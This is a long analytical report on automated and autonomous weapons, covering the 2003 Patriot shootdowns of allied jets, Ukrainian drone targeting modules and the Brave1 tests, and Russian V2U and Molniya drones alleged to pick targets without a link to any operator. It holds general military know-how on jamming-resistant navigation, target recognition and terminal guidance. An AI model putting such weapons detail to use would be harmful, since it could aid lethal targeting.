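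On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. The battalion's command centre accepted the report and labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched, and White was killed.

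Hawley's account of the last step differs from the public summary. The tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. Hawley's project team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, which makes his account somewhat more credible, but the boards' reports are classified and the conflict remains unresolved. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, without saying which.

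The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command wrote that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and there was no missile. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* describes how such "ghost tracks" arose when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The operators treated the second battery's report as independent confirmation of the first, but if the radars had interfered in this way, the same interference could have misled both batteries.

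Neither account gives the number of seconds available. The operators knew that two batteries and a headquarters agreed, but apparently did not know that a friendly jet was close to the predicted intercept. Hawley doubts that the launch crew realised at the time what it had hit. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

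According to Hawley, keeping launchers on standby, a safeguard introduced after the first shooting, helped to cause the second. It added a human decision, but it also turned a routine order to get ready into an order to fire, and the person giving the order did not realise this.

### Whether a veto closes the gap

Brookings notes that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". The usual argument for this arrangement is that the machine acts quickly and the person catches its mistakes. This works only if the person is paying attention, has information the machine lacks, and is willing to override it in the time available.

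The most obvious difficulty is keeping operators attentive. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that nobody can do this reliably. People are poor at watching for rare events, and an operator who only monitors a system is slower to notice a problem and to retake control. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness, in which the operator no longer has an up-to-date understanding of what is out there, what it means and what it will do next. This loss can also build up over years. In its own lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' skill at tracking other air traffic.

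Even an alert operator can trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it against other evidence. Hawley attributes it in Patriot crews more to the Army's training and culture than to individual carelessness. Operational tests had shown before the war that the software misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered this. Crews became good at the routine through what an Army board called "rote drills", but a crew that had never seen the system make a mistake would have little reason to suspect one.

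Requiring approval for each shot would not necessarily have helped. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. This fits the British account of the Tornado incident, in which the Patriot crew decided to launch. The operators had formal control, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

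The scarcity of real targets made the operators' task harder. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones. The rate of fatal error was much lower, at roughly one shooting per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements by American units hit allied aircraft. Operators who trusted the system were therefore right most of the time, which is partly why the habit of trusting it was so hard to break.

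Most of this evidence is retrospective. Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train, but it did not compare crews under controlled conditions, so it could not measure how often a supervisor would miss a given error. The closest thing to an experiment was an operational test in 2006, when a unit used a new command post and new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley reports, without giving a count, that shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events but had not met the performance objectives. The test therefore could not separate the software's effect from that of poor preparation, but it did show that new software and another layer of command were not enough by themselves.

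Giving people a larger role has also failed. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system can do much the same as Patriot, but the Navy trains its crews to make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on confusing displays and on a track number that the computer may have reassigned without an alert. The crew made this mistake despite having about four minutes, far longer than the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado.

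### The case for automatic engagement

None of this shows that a slower, more manual Patriot would have been safer overall. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Hawley, though critical, accepts that a crew facing many missiles at once could not manage the engagements manually, and that operators who trust the automation too little are also dangerous. Crews were still under time pressure in 2025, when Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar and the Patriot crews expected to have about two minutes "to either succeed or fail", according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*.

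Defenders of the system can also argue that the deaths were preventable without giving up automatic mode. This is persuasive for the Tornado, where the failed checks were ordinary ones, such as loading IFF codes and fitting a working warning light, but weaker for the F/A-18. If Hawley is right that the computer was following a false track, a missile that did not exist, better transponders would have done little. Clearer orders, or a display that made the firing mode obvious, might have prevented that shooting.

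There is less agreement about how much training could have achieved. Hawley wants crews with years of hands-on experience who have practised on difficult cases. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information when deciding whether to overrule the computer. It blames the development process, in which soldiers tried the software only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley also criticises that process, so the two views are partly compatible. But the Tornado case counts somewhat against the more pessimistic view, because a crew trained to recognise false alarms might have used the minute it had to wait.

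### What changed afterwards

The quickest and bluntest change came after the second shooting, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that getting permission is often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

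The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted Patriot to be operated in a way that gave crews more control over major actions. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a live query after take-off and altering the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

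The Army revised Patriot's software and added oversight to its firing decisions. As part of this effort, the command post in the 2006 test was meant to replace two people in a van with a larger team that had a fuller picture of the airspace. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. Army-sponsored researchers later built a desktop course, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, to introduce less experienced crews to how experts reason.

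Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that the system can be wrong. Yet in 2017 training was still not much longer than before, and soldiers left crew positions before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when the tests departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

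## Ukraine's drone modules: autonomy added one function at a time

Engineers built Patriot from the start to run a whole engagement, whereas Ukrainian drone companies take a cheap, manually flown drone and add modules that each take over one part of the pilot's job. The drone is usually a first-person-view (FPV) model, which the pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. A module is a small computer with software, often no bigger than a bar of soap, and sometimes has its own camera. By late 2026 the common modules could follow a target and fly the last stretch to it without a radio link, but a person nearly always chose the target.

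Much of the public detail comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in how well the modules perform.

### Four functions and how they connect

Visual navigation replaces satellite positioning, which both sides jam. The onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite images and terrain data, and estimates the drone's movement from how the view shifts. The autopilot uses the resulting position estimate to hold a route, so the pilot doesn't have to steer across country. By August 2026 some Ukrainian drones could follow a set route this way without constant human input, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026),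 a Ukrainian news report.

Once the drone is in the right area, automatic target recognition software detects objects in the camera's video, classifies each one, for example as a truck or a person, and marks its position in the image. This spares the operator from scanning the video, which people do badly when tired. A cheap onboard chip cannot run a large model, so developers train small ones on narrow sets of images and retrain them as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

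Tracking starts with one marked object. The software finds that object again in each new video frame, so nobody has to keep watching it. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a widely used module, adds a neural network that recognises the vehicle itself, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

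Terminal guidance turns the target's position in the camera image into flight commands, correcting for wind and the target's movement until impact. It takes over the final approach, which is probably the hardest part of flying an FPV drone.

CSIS describes how a pilot uses one of the most common systems, the VGI-9. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If it gets heavy, the pilot can switch to a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. The pilot then searches the video, confirms a target and activates the lock. The drone then flies itself, although the pilot can still nudge its path if the link survives. Tracking and terminal guidance are automatic, but the pilot does all the searching, recognising and choosing.

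In early 2025, the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly steered the final approach.

A drone with both recognition and tracking software is much closer to working without a pilot, because recognition software marks objects and tracking software needs a marked object to begin. The pilot's confirmation may be the only step in between, and a developer could probably remove it by changing only the software. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the difference between guiding a drone to a chosen target and letting it hunt is the whole ethical argument about these weapons, "compressed into a firmware roadmap".

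### How much the modules help

In early 2024, automatic final approach still did not work on small, cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and Russia had apparently abandoned a similar feature on its Lancet munition. A year later, CSIS reported that the modules raised the strike success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two.

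CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, which is correct only for a pilot who starts with a 20% success rate. For one who starts at 10%, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. In its main text, CSIS gives a success rate of 10–15% for most FPV missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. The gain for the skilled pilots would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so the modules seem to help average pilots far more than excellent ones.

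CSIS's figures seem to come from interviews, and it does not describe a trial that compared similar pilots with and without a module. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent similar preliminary results from one brigade, a rise from 20% to 80%. But CSIS had interviewed Azhnyuk too, so this is not independent confirmation. A hit may also do limited damage. Operators told CSIS that the drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which is usually enough to hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

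Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 metres. Early software could recognise a target from about 300 metres away, which left hardly any room to lock on before jamming cut the pilot's link. CSIS reports that this recognition range had grown to about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

### The Brave1 tests

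In September 2026 Ukraine published the results of what it called the first large-scale test of such modules under a single scenario. Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, ran the test with the defence ministry. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team passed if it scored two hits in at most three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement. Brave1's account, relayed in LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), matches this, except that it gives the lock-on distance as "more than" 500 metres.

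The tests are better evidence than a manufacturer's claim because all the companies had to meet the same criteria. With at most 21 flights in total, they can show that a module works but cannot confirm a success rate of 70–80%. If each attempt were independent, a module that hit its target half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, and one that hit 80% of the time would have about a 90% chance. The ministry does not mention any jamming, decoys or other vehicles near the target.

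The ministry describes the attack as "fully autonomous", but that description applies only to the part after the lock. The ministry does not say whether the pilot or the software chose the vehicle, and with only one target in the scenario, the two cases would have looked almost the same. It also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no starting figure, and the number would have risen anyway as units received more modules.

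### Ladders that end in a whole mission

The Fourth Law has published a five-stage plan, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the stages by name. The company had reached only the first stage in regular production by late 2026, although other Ukrainian developers had made progress on some of the later stages.

1. Last-mile terminal guidance is in mass production. In July 2026 DroneXL reported that the company's module had been certified on the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone whose pilot can mark a vehicle from up to 1,000 metres away.
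2. In autonomous bombing, the drone releases a bomb at the moment the computer chooses, and the pilot then flies it home. The company was testing this in a laboratory in March 2025 and does not appear to have announced a product since.
3. In autonomous search and destroy, neural networks find the target as well as follow it. This was also under test in March 2025. In October 2026 the company's staff were still telling reporters that people select the target.
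4. Navigation without satellite positioning was a future stage for The Fourth Law in March 2025, but other makers' drones already had it.
5. Automatic take-off and landing was also a future stage. A Ukrainian interceptor drone has since automated the launch, though it destroys itself or its target rather than landing after a successful attack.

In the first stage, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres of the flight. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched a Fourth Law pilot select an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

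The company hopes that a pilot will eventually need only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would fly there, drop its bomb, return and land, all in complete radio silence. If it also picked its own target, it would have mission-level autonomy, and nobody could intervene after launch. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR, told CSIS that it wants operators to upload a mission and have the drone find and attack targets within a set zone. The Harpy already does this against radars, but ZIR's drone would have to recognise its targets by camera.

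Interceptor drones have come closest to automating every function. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95% of the process of destroying a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. An operator selects the Shahed and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to it, recognises it and homes in. The operator can cancel at any time, according to the Czech news report *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (První zprávy, 2026). The 95% figure doesn't reflect how important each step is, since the remaining 5% includes the choice of target.

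Developers are also dividing functions between aircraft. In a test that the Kyiv Independent describes, an expensive reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course. It used the same camera for navigation and recognition, so the rain affected both.

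### Lyptsi and Spiderweb

An operation with no soldiers at the scene can still have very little autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the ground vehicles carried machine guns, others cleared mines, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control and were involved in every decision. The attack presumably depended on a working link to each machine.

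The drones in Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, had more autonomy than the Lyptsi machines, which would probably have been useless without a signal. Ukraine smuggled the drones in trucks to the edge of Russian air bases. According to 24 Канал, which relays a report by Business Insider, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and automatically struck designated targets. Nobody could have corrected a mistake after the signal was gone. People had therefore set the routes and targets beforehand, although the report does not explain who chose them or whether they picked individual aircraft.

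### Why people hand functions over

Jamming is the most immediate reason for adding autonomy. According to CSIS, Russia has portable jammers around valuable equipment and a strip of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too. Hills and buildings also block signals, especially as a drone descends. In the Reuters story *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot known as Mex recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and thought it would have been impossible without automatic guidance.

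Better radios would solve only part of the problem. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between a drone's camera and its pilot's commands. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves about 45 to 65 metres. The Hornet, a strike drone, connects to its operator by satellite, but a steep dive can interrupt the connection, so the target lock has to guide the drone through the rest of the attack even when there is no jamming.

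Operators are also scarce and in danger. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's manpower advantage at about three to one. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. It quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as wanting to "remove UAV operators from the battlefield", first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy.

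Terminal guidance alone does little to ease this shortage, because someone still has to fly each drone to the target area. For one person to run many drones, developers must also automate navigation and searching. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics gives this as a reason for autonomy, separate from jamming. But every extra drone leaves the operator less time to check each target, so the operator may keep the formal right to choose but have less and less chance to use it.

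Automation also reduces the skill needed to operate a drone. A pilot flying an FPV drone by hand has to control its throttle and its movement on three axes, often in bad weather and under threat of attack. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automated features in 30 minutes to a day. This allows more soldiers to operate drones, but the people choosing targets may have had little practice at judging them. Patriot crews had a similar problem after the Army cut their training.

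### What people still decide

People choose the area, decide whether a target is worth a drone, pick the object on the screen and switch on the autonomous mode. Long-range strikes require far more human work. A Lyutyi operator told CSIS about receiving a 15-to-20-page mission plan with satellite images and air-defence positions. Routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let these long-range drones choose targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

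Pilots of FPV drones now choose the target earlier in the flight. They can lock on from a kilometre away, outside the range of local jammers, but they have to judge a smaller and less distinct image than at 300 metres. Many drones still send low-resolution analogue video. A zoomed picture in the corner of the screen helps, but if jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the pilot cannot call the drone off, even if a closer view would have revealed a mistake.

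The volume of targets further limits what a person can check. Avengers, a defence ministry system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to The Cipher Brief, or more than one a minute, day and night. People still validate the targets. The article warns of a risk that tired analysts will approve them without a real review, but it does not measure how often this happens in Ukraine.

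Official policy is less clear than the ministry's statement that a human decides on each strike. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different systems or stages of use.

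### The argument over full autonomy

Azhnyuk argues that full autonomy could make Ukraine's FPV forces 100 times stronger, which matters a great deal to the smaller army. He answers the moral objection by saying that any tool can serve good or bad ends and that a human decides how to use it. This defence is reasonable for a module that flies to a target its pilot has picked, but weaker for the third stage of The Fourth Law's own plan, in which the human would decide to use the drone but not whom it attacks.

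Other developers do not want to go that far. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving and still had no product people could be sure of. The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* reports that Lorenz Meier, chief executive of Auterion, whose guidance chip is used on drones in Ukraine, compares the chip to a fire-and-forget missile for which a person sets the target.

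The technical objection is mostly about recognition. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Most of the training images came from cheap analogue cameras, and a small drone can carry only a computer with limited processing power. Bondar also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. Even Azhnyuk conceded that full autonomy was feasible only in one-off demonstrations and that he saw no prospect of mass deployment yet. Hardware and models have improved since then, but the products that The Fourth Law was showing in October 2026 still relied on a person to select the target.

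Some critics doubt that keeping a person in the process achieves much. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. The Patriot shootings support part of his argument. But an FPV pilot who searches the video and picks out a vehicle does more than approve a computer's suggestion, so the criticism applies better to drones whose software proposes targets.

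Ukraine may already have carried out one attack without human intervention. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that around 2024 ten quadcopters with no link to an operator flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, under instructions to attack whatever they recognised. People who later flew other drones over the area reportedly found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that this account is the only evidence. If it is true, the drones did not need to solve the problem that Bondar describes, because the people who sent them had assumed that everyone in the area was an enemy. Poor recognition is much less of an obstacle when users are prepared to attack anyone the drones find than when the drones must tell soldiers from civilians.

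## Russia's V2U and Molniya drones: missions with no link to an operator

Ukrainian drone pilots nearly always pick the target themselves, but some of the V2U and modified Molniya drones that Russia has used to attack Ukraine carry no equipment that would let a pilot do so. Ukrainian investigators say that onboard software picks the target instead. If they are right, these drones navigate, search, recognise, select and attack in a single flight, and nobody can intervene. They would also be doing this by camera in populated places, a much harder task than the Harpy's. There is good evidence that nobody could intervene, but the evidence that the drones chose their own targets is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from one side in the war.

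### What the captured V2Us contained

The V2U is a small winged drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Russia seems to have used it since February 2025. That May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", reported 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, examined captured V2Us and published its findings that June. It found a camera, a satellite positioning receiver, a laser sensor facing the ground, and a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson, a small processor board for robots. Calibre Defence thinks the drone can navigate by camera from preloaded images, as Ukraine's modules do. The laser measures height, which helps the drone fly low for long periods without satellite positioning, according to Bondar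 (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report from April. The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that detects objects in images.

The same drones had a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. HUR concluded that a pilot could use this link to fly the V2U like an FPV drone and attack a target manually. An early V2U could therefore fly with or without a pilot, and its parts are not enough to tell which happened on a given flight. In a public statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), HUR called the autonomous search for and selection of targets the drone's key feature. But HUR's database of captured components says only "automatic targeting possible", according to SMG Conferences, a conference organiser.

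In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported that Ukrainians had found at least three V2Us without a modem, and he called the drone fully autonomous. He said in Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* that jamming could not affect its control or navigation because there was no signal to suppress. Bondar similarly reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system.

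Bondar calls this a clear transition towards fully autonomous operation, but Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes a V2U from February 2026 that had a radio link again. Its Chinese modem passes signals from drone to drone, and Russia uses similar modems on several other types of drone to control them in real time. Russia may build the V2U both with and without a link, or it may have gone back to using one. Either way, identifying a drone as a V2U is not enough to show that nobody could intervene, so investigators have to check each wreck for a link.

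### Target selection, formations and the market at Velykyi Burluk

According to Bondar, the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which normally labels every object it detects with a category it learned in training. The difference matters to people on the ground because software that reacts to contrast and movement cannot distinguish an army truck from a delivery van, and software that uses labels can do so only if its developers trained it on that distinction.

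Calibre Defence thought that such a drone could pick out tanks and howitzers, which have distinctive shapes, but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that soldiers on both sides drive to the front, unless it saw people in uniform getting in. In June 2025 Calibre Defence could not tell what Russia had trained the V2U to attack, and Bondar's April 2026 report does not list target categories either.

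V2Us also seem to fly in groups. Bondar describes six or seven drones flying at staggered heights with distinctive markings painted on their wings. The drones may use their cameras to recognise each other by these markings and stay together without radio, though Bondar accepts that this is an inference. If air defences shoot one down, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. Drones that were only following the same programmed route would also look like a formation for much of the flight, and the markings might just help crews tell the drones apart. Neither possibility would explain the regrouping, but Bondar does not say how often anyone has seen it.

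In the best-known incident, on 24 May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in north-eastern Ukraine, and dived at a cluster of cars and people in the marketplace. In Bondar's account, the drones left a planned mission after detecting the crowd, formed the circle by themselves and attacked together, which would mean that they had made a decision as a group.

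That reading goes further than the evidence. Only someone who knew the drones' plan could tell that they had abandoned it, and presumably only the Russian unit knew it. The V2Us that Ukraine captured over the next two months also had modems, so an operator may have seen the market on video and ordered the attack. The most striking report of autonomous behaviour therefore dates from a period when an operator could still have controlled the drones.

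The harm is also poorly documented. Calibre Defence calls the attack on Velykyi Burluk an attempted strike and mentions no victims. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists death and injury but gives no numbers. Its text is AI-generated, and the six Ukrainian news items it is based on all date from the same five days in September 2025 and appear to repeat a single remark by Beskrestnov that a drone had attacked a crowd at a market. Bondar's report says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", but four months later Bondar described a different attack as the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The two statements are consistent if the V2U's earlier victims survived, or if Bondar thought any deaths were too poorly documented to count.

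### The Molniya strike of 6 July 2026

The later attack involved a Molniya, a much cruder aircraft. Volunteers first built it in garage workshops from foam and plywood, at a reported cost of around $300, before the Russian government paid for mass production. According to Bondar, the pilot of the standard version locks on to a target, and if the signal fails, the software keeps following whatever contrasting, moving object the pilot marked. The software doesn't classify the object, so it cannot find a target by itself.

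Reports of a different version appeared in 2026. On 1 July, the Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed a claim by Beskrestnov that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian target without a pilot. Two days later, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya on a large scale in the Zaporizhzhia region. Conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of it, presumably because many of them work by picking up radio signals.

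On 6 July a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The *New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August, and other outlets summarised it over the next day. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to that station, and software selected the target on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank.

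Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. The fatal drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. One of the computers was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation, as well as code that, the experts said, showed what kinds of target the software could recognise and attack.

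Outsiders have confirmed only which computer the drones carried. Ukrainian officials showed *New York Times* reporters two other wrecks, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, and said that it does not sell them in Russia and cannot trace resold ones. The account of what the software did still depends on the Ukrainian experts who read it.

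It is also unclear which drone the software came from. Meduza writes that the unencrypted computer was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but several Molniyas struck the city. The fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the *New York Times* article. If the experts read the code from a Molniya other than the fatal one, they would have to assume that both carried the same software. This is likely for drones from one attack but not certain, particularly during a test, when developers may be comparing versions. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

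Most headlines omitted the uncertainty. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) present the finding as fact. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) attributes it to Ukraine in the title and reports that the investigators believe they can prove it, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

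### What a missing antenna proves

The lack of antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody could intervene. A pilot who steers by video needs the drone to transmit that video, so a silent drone has no remote pilot, at least by radio. A silent drone could still receive orders, such as one to abort, but only if it had an antenna.

Investigators also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which some drones in this war trail behind them and which emits no radio signal. If a drone had used one, they would expect to find a spool in the wreckage. Drones that failed to explode are especially useful for these checks, because a blast can destroy a small antenna or modem and leave investigators unsure whether the drone had one. According to Meduza, some of the Molniyas stayed largely intact.

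None of this shows that the machine chose the target. For decades, people have been able to send a weapon to a preset point without a link. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study from late 2026 by Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored ones in the 1980s. A Molniya with a camera, terrain images and no antenna could do the same to reach coordinates that a person had entered.

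Some of the other evidence is also ambiguous. A Jetson can run target recognition, but it can also run only navigation, so its presence does not show what a weapon's software did. This also applies to the one HUR found in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August 2026. Large numbers of launches are weak evidence that pilots were absent, although Meduza includes launches in waves among the reasons for thinking the Molniyas autonomous. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, or more than 70 a day, well before the reports of a version without a pilot.

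The case that the drone selected its target depends almost entirely on the recognition code. If the code contains a category for propane tanks and passes a detected tank's position to the steering, the drone probably wasn't flying to preset coordinates, because it would have no use for such a category. Even then, the code would only show what the drone was able to do, not whether the software had found a tank before the drone hit the building. A drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall.

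People picked the petrol station. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Russia had already hit petrol stations in south-eastern Ukraine on the night before 1 July, and DSnews.ua reports that it struck others in the Kharkiv region on 6 July. This suggests that commanders had chosen petrol stations as a type of target and that the software only had to find a tank at a given site, a much narrower choice than a Harpy makes.

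Whether the Molniya "chose its own target" then depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. Either way, if the Ukrainian account of the hardware is right, the drone had mission-level autonomy, because nobody could intervene between launch and impact. A V2U that left its route to attack a market crowd would have made a far larger choice, but the evidence that this happened is weaker.

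### "Fully autonomous" at CSIS

Specialists disagree about how autonomous these drones are. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets, and generally needed some communication. By April 2026 Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U. The main new evidence between the two assessments was the V2U's missing modem.

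*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS brief by Bondar and Matt Mande published after a White House memorandum of June 2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with "its fully autonomous V2U drone". But it later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement.

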